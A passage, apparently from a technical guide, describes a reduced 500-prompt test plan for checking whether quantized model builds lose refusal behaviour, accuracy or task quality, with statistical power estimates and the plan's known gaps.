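A small team with one GPU can't run 16,000 prompts four times, but it could catch the worst builds with 500 prompts: 200 harmful requests, 100 harmless requests that look harmful, 100 factual questions with written answers, and 100 of its own tasks, including its longest inputs and every language it serves. It would run all 500 once on the original model and once on the build, then repeat the harmful requests on the original to measure how much results vary between runs. A language model can grade the answers, and someone on the team can read the pairs whose results differ, probably 50 to 75, plus 50 others. If the original is too large to run, a Q8_0 build is the best available reference, although the two smallest K2-Horizon models lost 0.9 to 3.3 points in builds between 8 and 5 bits.

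With 200 harmful requests, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 7 points in the refusal rate, and with 100 prompts it can detect changes of about 8 points in the other behaviours. The refusal test is sensitive enough to catch the builds that stopped refusing 20 to 40% of harmful requests, but a build with a 4-point drop would pass it more than half the time.

The short version also leaves out confidence and social bias, and it has too few prompts in any one language to show much about the model's quality in that language. A hobbyist or a team with an internal tool can probably accept those gaps, but a company that serves the public in Bengali would be releasing a build it had hardly tested in Bengali.
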